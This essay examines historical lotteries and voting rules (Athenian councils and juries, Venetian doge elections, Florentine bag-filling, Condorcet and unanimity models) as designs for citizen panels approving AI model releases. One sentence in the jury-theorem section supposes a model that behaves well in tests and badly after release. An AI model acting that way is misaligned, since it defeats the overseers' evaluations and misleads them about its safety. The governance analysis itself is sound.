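Most plans for citizen power over AI developers depend on a lottery. The fullest record of a state that relied on lotteries comes from Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BC. Much of it is in the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a description of the city's government traditionally credited to Aristotle, though a pupil may have written it. Athens combined its lotteries with elections, short terms and several ways of punishing officials, so the effect of the lottery alone is hard to judge.

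### The Council of 500

Athenian citizens voted on decrees in the Assembly, a mass meeting held about 40 times a year. The Assembly could not vote on a question until the Council of 500 had considered it, which gave the Council great influence over the city's decisions. Athens drew the Council's members by lot each year, fifty from each of its ten tribes. Each tribe was an artificial unit that joined villages from the coast, the interior and the city. As Demont explains in *Allotment and Democracy in Ancient Greece* (2010), this brought together men who had never met and weakened their dependence on local nobles. The tribal quotas worked like stratification in a modern lottery, but only for geography.

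The council of five hundred was too large to run Athens from day to day, so each tribe's fifty councillors took charge for about five weeks, in an order decided by another lottery. They called the meetings and wrote the agendas. Every day they drew lots to choose one of the fifty as president for a night and a day. He held the public seal and the keys to the temples where the city kept its money and records, and he had to stay at headquarters with a third of the fifty. Nobody could be president twice, so in an official year of 354 days about seven councillors in ten had a turn.

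When the Council or the Assembly met, the president chose nine more councillors by lot, one from each of the other tribes, and then drew one of the nine as chairman. The men who had written the agenda therefore did not run the meeting or count the votes. Anyone hoping to bribe the chairman could not find out who he was until that day.

A man could sit on the Council twice in his life and could hold any other civilian office only once. The Council had 15,000 places to fill over thirty years, so at least 7,500 different men must have served, in a city with roughly 30,000 citizens at any one time. Unlike a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an Athenian councillor had no patron to please, because nobody could give him another year in office.

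Athens also chose hundreds of other officials by lot. Most of them sat on boards of ten, often with one man from each tribe, and did routine work such as checking weights or repairing temples. A dishonest member had nine colleagues who might notice. The ten receivers of public money took in payments and divided the money among the officials on the same day. The next day they had to read the division aloud to the Council and ask whether anyone knew of any wrongdoing.

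The historian Mogens Herman Hansen, whom Demont quotes, thinks the Athenians used the lot because they wanted weak officials. An official with one short term and nine equal colleagues could not come to lead the state, so the Assembly and the courts stayed in charge. A company has no Assembly, so if directors drawn by lot were equally weak, the power they lacked would go to the executives.

### Juries drawn on the day of trial

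Each year Athens also drew 6,000 jurors, all over thirty, and on every court day it held a second lottery among those who turned up. Each man had a ticket with his name and a letter that placed him in one of ten sections of his tribe, and he dropped it into the chest for his section. An official shook the chests and drew one ticket from each. The man whose ticket was drawn had to hang up the rest of the tickets from that chest. Aristotle says the job went to a different person each time to prevent a permanent ticket-hanger from tampering with the results.

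The tickets went into an allotment machine, a slab with columns of slots and a tube down one side. An official filled the tube with black and white dice and released them one at a time. Each die applied to one row of tickets, and everyone in that row served if it was white or went home if it was black. With five columns to a machine, a tribe that needed fifty jurors used ten white dice. The surviving machines are marble and date from the second century BC, so historians have partly reconstructed the earlier ones, which were probably wooden.

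Each successful juror then drew a counter that assigned him to a court, and received a staff in that court's colour so that he could not enter another. A further draw assigned the presiding magistrates to the courts. According to Aristotle, this was meant to prevent anyone from packing a court with jurors of his choice. In the fifth century, a general called Anytus had bribed his jury and escaped conviction when he was tried for losing the outpost of Pylos.

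Athenian juries had 201 jurors for small private disputes and 401 for larger ones, while most public cases had about 500 and the gravest had 1,500. Aristotle thought that large bodies were harder to corrupt with money or influence than small ones. A water clock timed the two sides' speeches before the vote. Each juror had two bronze ballots, one with a hollow stem and one with a solid stem, and he covered the stems with his fingers so that nobody could see which he was using. He got his pay token only after he had voted.

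Athenian jurors voted straight after the speeches, with no neutral expert to question and no time set aside for discussion. A citizen jury on an AI release would work quite differently. Athens therefore provides evidence about how to prevent jury rigging, but very little about how well ordinary people reason together about technical material.

The Athenian Council used to approve the plans for public buildings, but the Athenians came to believe that it showed favouritism and gave the job to a jury chosen by lot. Councillors were also chosen by lot, but they served for a year, long enough for people with a stake in the Council's decisions to get to know them, while jurors served for only a day. A standing citizen panel at an AI developer would have the same weakness as the Council.

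### Checks before, during and after office

A lottery can pick anyone, so Athens examined each person before he took office. The examiners asked who his parents and grandparents were, and whether he treated his parents well, paid his taxes and had done his military service. They then asked if anyone present wished to accuse him. The examination checked whether he was a citizen in good standing, not whether he was competent, and a court made the final decision. An AI company might similarly ask prospective panel members about shareholdings and family ties to the staff, which would remove obvious conflicts of interest while leaving the draw random.

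The Assembly voted in each five-week period of the year on whether officials were doing their jobs properly. When the year ended, ten auditors, also drawn by lot, examined the accounts of everyone who had held office. If a jury found that an official had embezzled money or taken bribes, he had to repay ten times the amount. Any citizen could bring a further charge in the three days after an official passed his audit. Rotation made the audit easier, since a man who had left office could no longer hide the records or threaten the people who kept them.

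Athens also had a check on people who held no office. Any citizen could propose a decree in the Assembly, but any other citizen could then prosecute him on the ground that it broke the law. The threat of a trial gave speakers a reason to think before they asked an excited crowd for something illegal. A developer could copy this by letting employees challenge any executive who proposed a change that broke the company's published safety rules. A panel that the executive had not chosen would hear the challenge.

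In 411 BC, during a war that was going badly, a group of wealthy citizens set out to replace the democracy with a council of their own, the Four Hundred. They understood how much this check mattered. Before they wrote a new constitution, a committee approved by the Assembly abolished prosecutions for illegal proposals and set the death penalty for anyone who attempted one. A citizen veto that existed only in company policy would be just as easy to repeal.

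### Elected generals and other technical posts

The Athenians elected ten generals each year instead of choosing them by lot, and a general could stand again as often as he liked. They also elected the treasurer of the military fund, the shipbuilders and the superintendent of the city's springs. Experience helped in these jobs, and a mistake could lose a war or leave people without water.

Buchstein (2015), in *Countering the "Democracy Thesis"*, points out that Athens filled seats on boards and councils by lot but elected people to its leading posts. He argues that Socrates' famous objection to the lottery therefore never fitted Athens. Socrates had complained that choosing a government by lot was as foolish as choosing a ship's pilot that way. Even the Old Oligarch, a writer of the time who was hostile to the democracy, observed that the common people had no wish to draw lots for the generalship,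 because their own safety depended on it.

In an AI company, the people who run security and design the tests for dangerous capabilities hold the posts most like the Athenian generalship. Athenian practice suggests choosing them for skill and letting them stay, while making them face frequent votes of confidence and a full audit, as the generals did. If the Assembly voted against a general, he went on trial, and he got his command back only if the jury acquitted him.

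Election had drawbacks too. Aristotle describes a period in the mid-fifth century when generals were chosen for their family standing and had no military experience, and expeditions repeatedly lost about two or three thousand men each. Re-election could also let one man gain great influence. Pericles won the generalship fifteen times, and the historian Thucydides thought Athens in those years was a democracy only in name. A developer that exempted its technical leaders from rotation would run a similar risk.

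### The trial of the generals

In 406 BC an Athenian fleet defeated the Spartans near the Arginusae islands, but a storm stopped the crews from picking up shipwrecked sailors, and many drowned. Athens removed the generals from office, and six of them came home to face the Assembly. Xenophon says in *Hellenica* that they had nearly persuaded the Assembly that the storm was to blame, but the meeting ended without a vote because it was too dark to count hands.

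According to Xenophon, the generals' opponents used the delay to bribe a councillor, Callixeinus, to accuse the generals, and sent people dressed in mourning to the next meeting to pose as relatives of the dead. The Council then put forward Callixeinus's motion that the Assembly should judge all the generals by a single vote without hearing them again. Several citizens began a prosecution for illegal proposal, as the law intended. The crowd shouted that it was monstrous to stop the people from doing whatever they wished. The objectors dropped the prosecution when one speaker moved that they should stand trial with the generals.

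Some of the councillors on duty refused to put an unlawful motion to the vote. When the crowd threatened them too, all of them gave in except Socrates, who happened to be serving that year. According to Xenophon (Perseus digital library), the Assembly first voted to try the generals separately, but after an objection it voted again and chose a single trial. It condemned eight generals and executed the six who were in Athens. Aristotle puts the number condemned at ten. The Athenians soon regretted the decision and ordered the prosecution of the men who had misled them, but the accused escaped before their trials.

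Xenophon admired Socrates and disliked the democracy, so his story of bribes and false mourners may be unfair. The outline of his account is harder to doubt, because Aristotle also says that agitators led the people astray and that a single vote condemned the generals together. A mass meeting made the decision, so the case is not a fair test of a small jury that hears both sides. But the Council, which was chosen by lot, brought the unlawful motion and then failed to stop it.

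The law already contained the right safeguards, but they failed because the people who tried to use them had no protection from the crowd. Members of a citizen panel at an AI company would face pressure from managers or angry users more than from a crowd. They too would need a way to halt a vote that broke the rules, one that the majority in the room could not take away.

### Who was in the draw

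Athenian equality applied only to a minority. *Athens as a democratic precedent*, a post on the blog Equality by Lot, puts the population at about 300,000, of whom only 30,000 were full citizens. Women, slaves and foreign residents could not take part, and a law that Pericles proposed also excluded men whose parents were not both of citizen birth. If a young man claimed citizenship and a court decided that he was not free-born, the state sold him as a slave.

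Pay brought more eligible citizens into the draw. Athens at first paid nothing for attending the Assembly, and people stayed away until it introduced a small payment and then raised it twice. But candidates for posts filled by lot were still volunteers, so the draw had the same self-selection that affects modern civic lotteries. In Aristophanes' comedy *The Wasps*, the jurors are old men who need the money and have become addicted to judging. Critics complained that once jury service was paid, the better-off no longer came forward.

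Athens's allies helped pay for the system but had no part in it. Athens increasingly treated these Greek cities as subjects, and Aristotle says that their tribute, along with taxes, supported more than 20,000 Athenians, including the 6,000 jurors. A fair lottery among an AI developer's own employees would similarly leave everyone else without a part in its decisions. A lottery distributes power among the people in the pool, but someone has to decide by other means who belongs in it.

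It is also hard to tell how much of Athens's success came from the lot, because the city governed itself this way for generations and for part of that time had silver mines, a powerful navy and an empire. Its citizens could see the walls and warships they were voting about, but a panel judging an AI model could not see its subject in the same way. An Athenian jury's verdict was final because the jury was part of the state, whereas directors, shareholders and courts could all overrule a company panel.

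### Was the lot democratic in its own time?

Advocates of citizens' assemblies often say that the Greeks regarded lotteries as democratic and elections as oligarchic. Aristotle says almost exactly that in his *Politics*, and the political theorist Bernard Manin made the idea influential again in the 1990s.

Buchstein thinks it is wrong to treat the lot as inherently democratic. He points out that Pericles, in the most famous speech in praise of Athenian democracy, does not mention the lot and says that Athens chooses men for office by merit rather than by rotation. Most of the writers who made the lot a symbol of democracy were opponents of democracy, including Plato, who compared the democratic character to a man ruled by whichever desire came up in the draw. Even Plato changed his mind in old age and filled many offices in his imaginary city by a mixture of election and lot. The oligarchs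 of 411 BC also planned to use lotteries to fill minor offices and to decide which of four councils should govern first.

Demont comes to a similar conclusion from earlier evidence. He argues that the lot began as an aristocratic and religious practice and became democratic only as Athens made more people eligible. In Homer, Greek warriors draw lots to decide which of them will fight Hector, the Trojan champion. Solon, the lawgiver of the early sixth century BC, is said to have had nine chief magistrates drawn by lot from forty men of good family. Hansen finds no reliable source that links the choice of officials to the will of the gods, but Demont points to Plato's remark that the gods love rule by lot.

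Buchstein's case depends heavily on what democrats did not say, and very little of their writing survives. The historian Herodotus also provides some evidence against it, in a debate where Otanes argues for majority rule and lists the choice of officials by lot among its merits. Buchstein discounts this partly because Otanes calls his system equality under law rather than democracy, but that seems a weak reason, since Otanes is defending majority rule.

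Demont's view fits the facts best. A draw among forty nobles shares power only among nobles, and a draw among senior managers would likewise share it only among managers. A developer could truthfully say that it had chosen a panel at random even if it had given the public no power.

### Rome and the mutual veto

Rome elected its leaders and tried to restrain them by giving each office to more than one person. After the Romans expelled their last king, they replaced him with two consuls, each with full authority and the power to veto the other's actions. Both left office after a year. The Romans wanted to keep a strong executive without getting another king.

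Ordinary Romans needed protection from the aristocrats who held these offices, and got it from the tribunes, who eventually numbered ten. A single tribune could veto an act of a magistrate, a decree of the Senate or a proposal by another tribune. The veto made it very hard to oppress people quickly, but also hard to reform anything. In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed giving public land to the poor, and his colleague Marcus Octavius vetoed it. Gracchus asked the voters to remove Octavius from office, and they did. Within months a group of senators and their followers beat Gracchus to death.

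A veto worked only as long as other people respected it. In 59 BC the consul Bibulus tried to block the laws of his fellow consul, Julius Caesar. Caesar's supporters attacked Bibulus in the Forum, and he spent most of the year at home issuing objections that Caesar ignored. Rome had no independent court that could have ordered Caesar to stop. Because modern companies are subject to such courts, we cannot infer from the Roman case whether a veto written into an enforceable contract would hold.

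Two equal commanders could also be dangerous when a decision was urgent. Ancient accounts say that before the battle of Cannae in 216 BC the consuls commanded on alternate days, and that the bolder one led the army into a catastrophic defeat on his day. If two executives took turns holding the power to authorise a risky training run, the less cautious one could wait for their turn and approve it. Requiring both to agree would prevent this, but it would also block action whenever they disagreed.

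### Choosing the doge of Venice

Venetians worried instead that one of their great families would gain permanent control of the state. The doge, who led the republic, held office for life, so a family that won the post might keep it for decades. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, Venice chose the doge in ten rounds that alternated between lottery and election. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2018) describes each round.

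| Round | Method | People chosen | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot, from the Great Council | 30 | – |
| 2 | Lot | 9 | – |
| 3 | Election | 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot | 12 | – |
| 5 | Election | 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot | 9 | – |
| 7 | Election | 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot | 11 | – |
| 9 | Election | 41 | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Election | The doge | 25 of 41 |

According to a chronicle of the first election under these rules, in Fordham's *The Chronicles of Venice*, each member of the Great Council took a ball of wax, and thirty of the balls had a slip of parchment inside. In later rounds an eleven-year-old boy drew the balls from a hat. The chronicle has eight of the twelve agreeing in the fifth round, while Molinari has nine.

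The lotteries made the result hard to fix. A family did not know which nine or eleven people it would need to influence, and by the time it found out, the next draw was about to replace them. The elections then filtered out people whom few trusted, because three members of a committee of nine could keep any name off the list. No family could have more than one member on a committee, and relatives could not vote on a nominee. In the published version of the paper, Molinari (2020) adds that the authorities isolated the voters from outside contact.

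*Electing the Doge of Venice* (Mowbray and Gollmann, 2007) found that the procedure gave minorities some chance of success, made popular candidates more likely to win and offered some resistance to corruption. The first doge elected under it was Lorenzo Tiepolo, whose father had also been doge. The new rules did not keep powerful families out of the office, though his election does not prove that anyone cheated.

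Venice held the draw within the Great Council, an assembly of male aristocrats that grew from 480 members to more than 2,000. The rules were meant to protect these aristocrats from one another, not to give ordinary Venetians power. A similar lottery could help a shared oversight body whose member companies each feared that a rival would control the chair, but it would not help the public unless members of the public could also be drawn.

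Venice was unusually stable, and Molinari thinks the voting rules may have contributed, though it is hard to be sure. Genoa, a similar trading republic, also tried an elaborate scheme. In 1528 it divided its ruling class into 28 groups and combined votes and lotteries to give them equal representation. Molinari simulated the rounds in *Much ado about nothing* and found the system heavily biased, so it could not bring the peace its designers wanted. A complicated procedure can look fair and still favour someone, and participants may not be able to tell.

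The doge had much less power than a modern chief executive, because several councils took most of the real decisions. Venice is therefore not evidence that a clever way of choosing a powerful leader would restrain him afterwards. The first election under the new rules came seventeen days after the old doge's burial. A developer could reasonably take that long to choose a chief executive, but it would need to decide much faster whether to stop a training run that has gone wrong.

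### Who filled the bags in Florence

Florence tried to stop anyone from holding power for long. The nine members of the Signoria, its chief executive body, served for only two months. According to Brown University's online records of the city's officials, a reform of 1328 introduced a lottery for the highest offices. Every few years a committee voted on which citizens were fit to serve. Officials then put the approved names into bags and drew from them whenever a term ended.

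*Online Tratte of Office Holders 1282-1532* (Herlihy, Litchfield and colleagues, 2000) shows the leather bags from a drawing of lots in 1431, painted with the arms of Florence's quarters, and the rolled paper slips they held. One slip has the name of Zanobi Strozzi, who was 19 and too young to serve. His name was drawn for high office only once, 41 years later, and he did not take his seat.

With so many short terms, hundreds of men could expect a turn in government, which gave ambitious families a reason to support the republic. But two months was barely enough time to learn a job, so influence passed to those who stayed, such as the permanent secretaries and the political bosses who advised one Signoria after another. Even before the Medici, a small group of leading families dominated the city from 1393 to 1434, according to a French edition of Machiavelli's *Discursus florentinarum rerum*.

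In 1433, rivals of the Medici, a banking family, exiled its head, Cosimo. A year later the lottery produced a Signoria full of his friends, which called him home. Cosimo did not intend to depend on luck again. A special commission banished his leading opponents, and his allies took charge of the officials who filled the bags with names. These officials gained the power to put in only a few names for each drawing of the Signoria, all of them men the regime trusted. The draws continued, and governments still changed every two months. Cosimo seldom held the top office himself and did not need to, because his allies controlled who could be drawn.

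A made-up example shows how much power lay in choosing the names that went into the bag. Suppose a bag contains 1,000 names and 100 of them are friends of Cosimo. If officials draw nine, he can expect about one friend in the government. If his allies instead fill the bag with only twelve names, all friends of his, then all nine names drawn will be friends. Both draws are random, so an inspector who watched only the drawing would find nothing wrong with either.

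*Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture*, by Belloc, Drago and colleagues, treats the rise of the Medici in Florence as a case of capture in a system that combined elections with lotteries. Athens had the same problem on a smaller scale when its villages, which ran the draw for some offices, began selling the posts. The city responded by moving most of those draws to the tribes. When the Thirty, a brutal group of oligarchs, took over Athens in 404 BC, they kept a Council of 500 but appointed its members from 1,000 candidates they had selected.

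Florence's rulers could exile their opponents, which no AI company can do, so we cannot infer from the city's history how far a company's managers would go to control a citizen panel, or how often they would succeed. But a company could easily use the same method of controlling the list from which names are drawn. It could draw the panel from registered users, from people who had passed its own training course or from a list prepared by a friendly consultant, and then invite journalists to watch the draw. To prevent this, an outside body would have to compile the list, for example from an electoral roll, and publish the rules for removing anyone from it. That body would also have to keep the job even if the company's leaders came to dislike the panel's decisions.

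## What theory says about voting rules, panel size and turnover

Athens, Venice and Florence each combined several devices, whereas in a mathematical model we can change one feature and hold the others fixed. But such models depend on assumptions about how often people judge correctly and how much they influence each other, and some of the best-known results no longer hold when those assumptions change.

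### Fifteen people vote on a release

Suppose a panel of 15 people decides whether a developer may release a model. The members cannot be sure whether the model is safe. Each of them votes to release a safe model with probability 0.8 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3, and nobody's vote depends on anyone else's. If release needs *m* votes, the chance that the panel releases an unsafe model is

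Σ C(15, *k*) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7¹⁵⁻ᵏ, adding up the terms from *k* = *m* to *k* = 15.

Here C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to pick which *k* members vote yes. Replacing 0.3 and 0.7 with 0.8 and 0.2 gives the chance for a safe model.

| Votes needed | Chance of releasing an unsafe model | Chance of releasing a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (majority) | 5.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 (two-thirds) | 0.4% | 93.9% |
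| 12 (four-fifths) | 0.009% | 64.8% |
| 15 (unanimity) | About 1 in 70 million | 3.5% |

Even a simple majority is a large improvement on one member deciding alone, who would release 30% of unsafe models. A two-thirds rule prevents more than nine-tenths of the wrongful releases that a simple majority would allow, but it also blocks about one safe model in 16. A unanimity rule blocks nearly all models, whether safe or unsafe.

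Unanimity would be the best rule if delay did no harm, but a blocked model might have helped doctors or found security flaws. Suppose the panel considers 1,000 models and one in ten is unsafe. A majority rule lets through about five unsafe models and blocks about four safe ones. The two-thirds rule lets through 0.4 unsafe models on average and blocks 55 safe ones. The two-thirds rule therefore stops between four and five more unsafe models but blocks 51 more safe ones, which is worthwhile only if releasing an unsafe model does at least 11 times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

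Requiring more votes quickly becomes harder to justify. Each time a no vote becomes a yes, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of (0.8 ÷ 0.3) × (0.7 ÷ 0.2), or about 9.3. Once ten members have voted yes, the model is very probably safe, so requiring an eleventh vote is justified only if a wrongful release is more than about 310 times as bad as a wrongful block. Requiring a fifteenth is justified only if it is more than 2.4 million times as bad. The best rule is 11 votes if a wrongful release is 1,000 times as bad, and 12 if it is 10,000 times as bad. A citizens' assembly could reasonably decide in advance how much worse a wrongful release is.

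The default outcome and the number of attempts allowed matter as much as the number of votes required. If the developer may release the model unless ten members vote to stop it, six votes are enough for release, and the chance of releasing an unsafe model rises to 28%. If the developer can take the same unsafe model to ten new panels in turn, the chance that at least one approves it is about 40% under majority rule and below 4% under the two-thirds rule.

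### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that large groups can be much more reliable than their members. If each of an odd number *n* of voters is right with probability *p*, independently of the rest, a majority is right with probability

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where the sum runs from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*.

If each member is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the panel and approaches certainty. On the release panel, for example, members who are each right about an unsafe model 70% of the time form a majority that is right 95% of the time. If members are right only 60% of the time, the majority is right 79% of the time on a panel of 15 and 98% of the time on a panel of 101.

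When *p* is below one half, the same formula shows that a majority vote is less accurate than a coin toss and that larger panels do worse. If each member is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 21% of the time on a panel of 15 and only 2% of the time on a panel of 101.

Sensible people can be worse than chance on particular questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of a trial in which the witnesses seem honest but are lying. Most jurors judge most trials correctly, but they will probably get this one wrong. A model that behaves well in tests and badly after release would put a panel in the same position, and adding members would make the wrong verdict more likely.

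The theorem also assumes that everyone is equally competent. If an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. This is the best mathematical argument for leaving safety decisions to a few specialists. The argument is weaker when nobody can reliably identify the specialists, or when they all work for the company. It does not count against enlarging a panel chosen by lottery, because the extra members are on average as competent as the others.

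Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer before anyone votes. Whether a model meets a published release standard usually has a correct answer, though the evidence may be too thin to reveal it, but how much risk the public should accept may not have one. The theorem therefore gives more support to citizen juries, which answer defined questions, than to assemblies that settle values. An assembly may still deserve its power for a different reason, which is that its members represent the public fairly.

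### When everyone reads the same briefing

The assumption that votes are independent causes the most trouble for an AI panel. A secret ballot prevents members from copying each other's votes but does not make their errors independent if they all relied on the same evidence.

Suppose the developer gives all the panel's members the same briefing on each model. The briefing is sound four times in five, and each member who reads a sound briefing is right with probability 0.9. It is misleading one time in five, and then every member votes the wrong way. Each member is therefore right 72% of the time overall. Condorcet's formula would give a panel of 15 an accuracy of 97%, but its real accuracy is 80%. A panel of a million would also be right 80% of the time, because it would be wrong whenever the briefing was wrong.

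The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a more realistic version of the theorem that has such a ceiling. This version assumes that conditions help people judge correctly at least as often as they mislead them to the same degree. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way. A developer that wants a better verdict from a panel of 15 should therefore improve the evidence before adding members.

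One way to do that is to obtain more briefings. Suppose three teams write separate briefings, each misleading one time in five, and five panel members read each one. If the teams err independently, the panel's accuracy rises from 80% to about 87%. Accuracy will not improve if all three teams use the same faulty test results, so at least one team needs to run its own tests on the model.

When panel members share what they have learned, each can draw on more evidence, but their judgements also become more alike. Discussion is most useful when members arrive with different information, so members who have all read only the company's briefing have little to share.

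### Why unanimity can be less safe than it looks

The earlier calculation also assumed that members vote according to their own impressions. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that when a conviction must be unanimous, jurors may have good reason to vote against their own impressions, and the rule can then lead to frequent wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. The same reasoning applies to a panel that must agree unanimously to release a model.

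A member who privately doubts that the model is safe can change the outcome only if the other 14 all vote for release, since otherwise the panel blocks the model whatever she does. If those 14 are voting on their own impressions, their agreement makes the odds more than two million to one that the model is safe, even after counting her own doubts. She should therefore vote for release.

The other members can reason in the same way, so their yes votes are weaker evidence of safety than she supposed. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pattern of voting in which no member would gain by voting differently on her own. Suppose that every member considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as blocking a safe one, and that one model in ten is unsafe. In the equilibrium, members with a good impression always vote yes, and members with doubts still vote yes 58% of the time. The panel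 then releases about one in 190 unsafe models, instead of one in 70 million, and it releases only 27% of safe models.

Under the two-thirds rule, the panel releases 0.4% of unsafe models and 94% of safe ones, both better than under unanimity. Members also have no reason to vote against their impressions. A member's vote matters only when the other 14 have split nine to five, and with the evidence so evenly balanced, the member's own impression should decide. Unanimity remains worse even with a very large panel, which releases about 0.6% of unsafe models and 23% of safe ones.

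*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) replies that real jurors talk before they vote, and that a jury can fail to reach a verdict, which leads to a new trial. Either feature can restore honest voting. In the release example, the members could take a straw poll and agree to all vote for release if at least ten of them favour it. As long as they all want the same thing, nobody has a reason to lie in the poll, and the unanimity rule gives the same results as the two-thirds rule. But a member who cared much more about the launch date than the others did would have a reason to lie.

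How much this affects a citizen panel depends on whether ordinary people reason strategically. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) found that many individuals did so in the laboratory, though the theory predicted group decisions less well.

### When agreement is a bad sign

A panel might also agree because somebody has captured it. The political scientist Torun Dewan applies this idea to the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, in *When Consensus Acquits*. Under Talmudic law, a bench of 23 or 71 judges tried capital cases, and if every judge voted to convict, the accused went free. Dewan argues that this rule makes sense as a defence against a ruler who can force a whole court to convict.

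The same argument applies to the panel of 15. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the developer controls the entire panel, which then votes unanimously for release whether or not the model is safe. Independent panels are rarely unanimous, even about safe models, so controlled panels will produce a large share of unanimous votes. A unanimous vote for release therefore multiplies the odds that the model is safe by only 4.5, little more than a nine-to-six vote does. A vote of 14 to one multiplies them by more than 260,000, because the one dissent shows that the developer does not control the panel.

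In Dewan's model, the captor buys or seizes the whole bench at once, and Dewan argues that arranging any verdict other than a unanimous one would cost more. That may have been true of a king, but a company would be more likely to win over members one at a time, and it could easily arrange for one friendly member to vote no. Dewan himself says the rule is unsuited to a court where capture works through a standing majority. A sensible compromise would be to let a unanimous release vote stand only after outside inspectors had checked how the panel got its evidence. The Sanhedrin's practice of having junior judges vote first is also easy to copy, and it stops them from just following their seniors.

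### The cost of getting people to agree

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analyzed voting rules without assuming that there is a correct answer. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter available on Econlib, they ask which rule a person would choose before knowing what the group will vote on. That person weighs two costs. External costs are the harms that other people's decisions will impose on him. Decision costs are the time and effort that agreement takes.

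External costs fall as the rule becomes stricter. If any one resident could order the city to repair a road, everyone would order repairs to their own street, and other taxpayers would pay most of the bill. Requiring more people to agree would prevent many of these orders, and under unanimity nobody would pay for a repair they opposed. Decision costs, however, rise with stricter rules. A group that needs only half its members can ignore someone who makes unreasonable demands and ask somebody else. Under unanimity the group needs everyone's agreement, so each member can hold out for a reward. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

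Suppose each member of the release panel has a 2% chance of being someone who will refuse to agree whatever the evidence. Under unanimity, there is a 26% chance that the panel has at least one such member, who would block every model. Under the two-thirds rule, blocking would take six such members, which will almost never happen. More generally, Buchanan and Tullock argue in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that the costs of reaching a decision are the only rational economic reason to accept anything less than unanimity.

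Their approach implies that one body should use different rules for different questions. People will want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their basic rights but can accept a lower threshold for routine business. An AI panel could require a majority to order another week of testing and a supermajority to approve a release that might cause mass harm.

Unanimity, however, protects only the people who have a vote. Nine executives who must all agree can impose a serious risk on a hospital patient. The harms that matter most in AI fall on people outside the panel, so who sits on it matters more than how many members must agree. If a dangerous training run continues until the panel votes to stop it, unanimity also gives the least protection of any rule. Where members cast weighted votes, as some shared bodies allow, the share of votes required does not determine how many members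 must agree.

### Contradictory majorities

A panel often has to answer several connected questions, and its majority answers can contradict each other even when every member is consistent. Suppose a model may go on sale only if its dangerous capabilities are below a limit and its safeguards work. On a panel of fifteen, five members think it passes both tests, five think it passes only the capability test, and five think it passes only the safeguards test. If the panel votes on each test separately, the model passes both by ten to five, but if it votes directly on whether the model may go on sale, the answer is no by ten to five.

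| Members | Capabilities below the limit? | Safeguards work? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | No | Yes | No |
| Whole panel | Yes, 10 to 5 | Yes, 10 to 5 | No, 10 to 5 |

The panel releases the model if it votes on each test and draws the conclusion that follows from those votes, but blocks it by two to one if it votes only on release. Whoever chooses the procedure can therefore choose the result without changing anyone's mind or breaking any rule.

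*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a company owned by its workers, where three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. The tests for buying it are that the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the sacrifice is bearable. Each test wins two votes out of three, but each worker thinks a different test fails, so all three vote against buying the guard.

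List and Pettit proved that replacing majority voting with another rule does not remove the problem if the new rule must work for any consistent set of individual views, give every member equal weight, and treat every question in the same way. No rule that meets these three conditions always produces complete and logically consistent group judgements on connected questions.

A panel can avoid contradictions by giving something up. It can vote only on the tests and derive the conclusion from the results, but then it no longer treats the questions alike. It can let a chair settle contradictions, but then members are no longer equal. It can also require a large enough supermajority. With three connected questions, any threshold above two-thirds prevents contradictions, so 11 votes out of 15 would be enough, though the panel might then fail to decide some questions. Discussion sometimes helps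 too, because majority votes will be consistent if members come to differ along a single scale, such as from most cautious to least.

Voting on the tests seems best for a citizen jury that applies a published standard, because the panel can then give reasons that support its verdict. But in the example, the panel releases a model that ten of its 15 members think is unsafe. A second vote on the conclusion, which could delay a release but not authorize one, would guard against that. The panel's remit should set the procedure before anyone has seen the model's test results.

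### How large a sample the public needs

Panel size also matters if the panel is supposed to represent the public, because a small random sample can easily be unlike the population. For a group that makes up a share *s* of the population, the typical error in its share of *n* seats is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), so halving the error takes four times as many people. If the group is 30% of the public, the typical error is about 12 percentage points on a panel of 15 and less than 5 on an assembly of 100.

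The difference is greater when a majority decides. If 30% of the public holds a view, its supporters have a 5% chance of getting at least eight seats out of 15, and about a 1 in 110,000 chance of getting at least 51 out of 100. A group that makes up 5% of the population will be absent from 46% of panels of 15, but from fewer than 1% of panels of 100.

A jury of 15 is therefore too small to represent the public's decision on a question that divides people by their values. It may still be large enough to judge whether a model meets a fixed standard, provided its members' accuracy does not depend much on which groups they come from.

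These figures assume that everyone invited accepts. Suppose that 30% of the public strongly opposes AI, and that 10% of these opponents accept, compared with 3% of everyone else. Opponents then make up 59% of the volunteers. If organisers draw the panel at random from these volunteers, opponents win a majority on 76% of panels of 15 and about 95% of panels of 100. A larger panel reduces random error, so it more reliably reproduces the majority that self-selection created.

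### Algorithms for choosing among volunteers

*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) explains that organisers usually deal with self-selection in two stages. They first invite a large random sample of people and form a pool from those who volunteer. Software then selects a panel from the pool to meet quotas. A panel of 100 might need exactly 50 women and between 20 and 23 members with a college degree.

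Quotas can make it impossible to give all volunteers the same chance of a seat. If half the population has degrees but 160 of the 200 volunteers do, a panel of 40 that matches the population needs 20 graduates and 20 non-graduates. Each graduate then has a 12.5% chance of a seat, and each non-graduate has a 50% chance. Giving everyone an equal 20% chance would produce a panel with 32 graduates on average.

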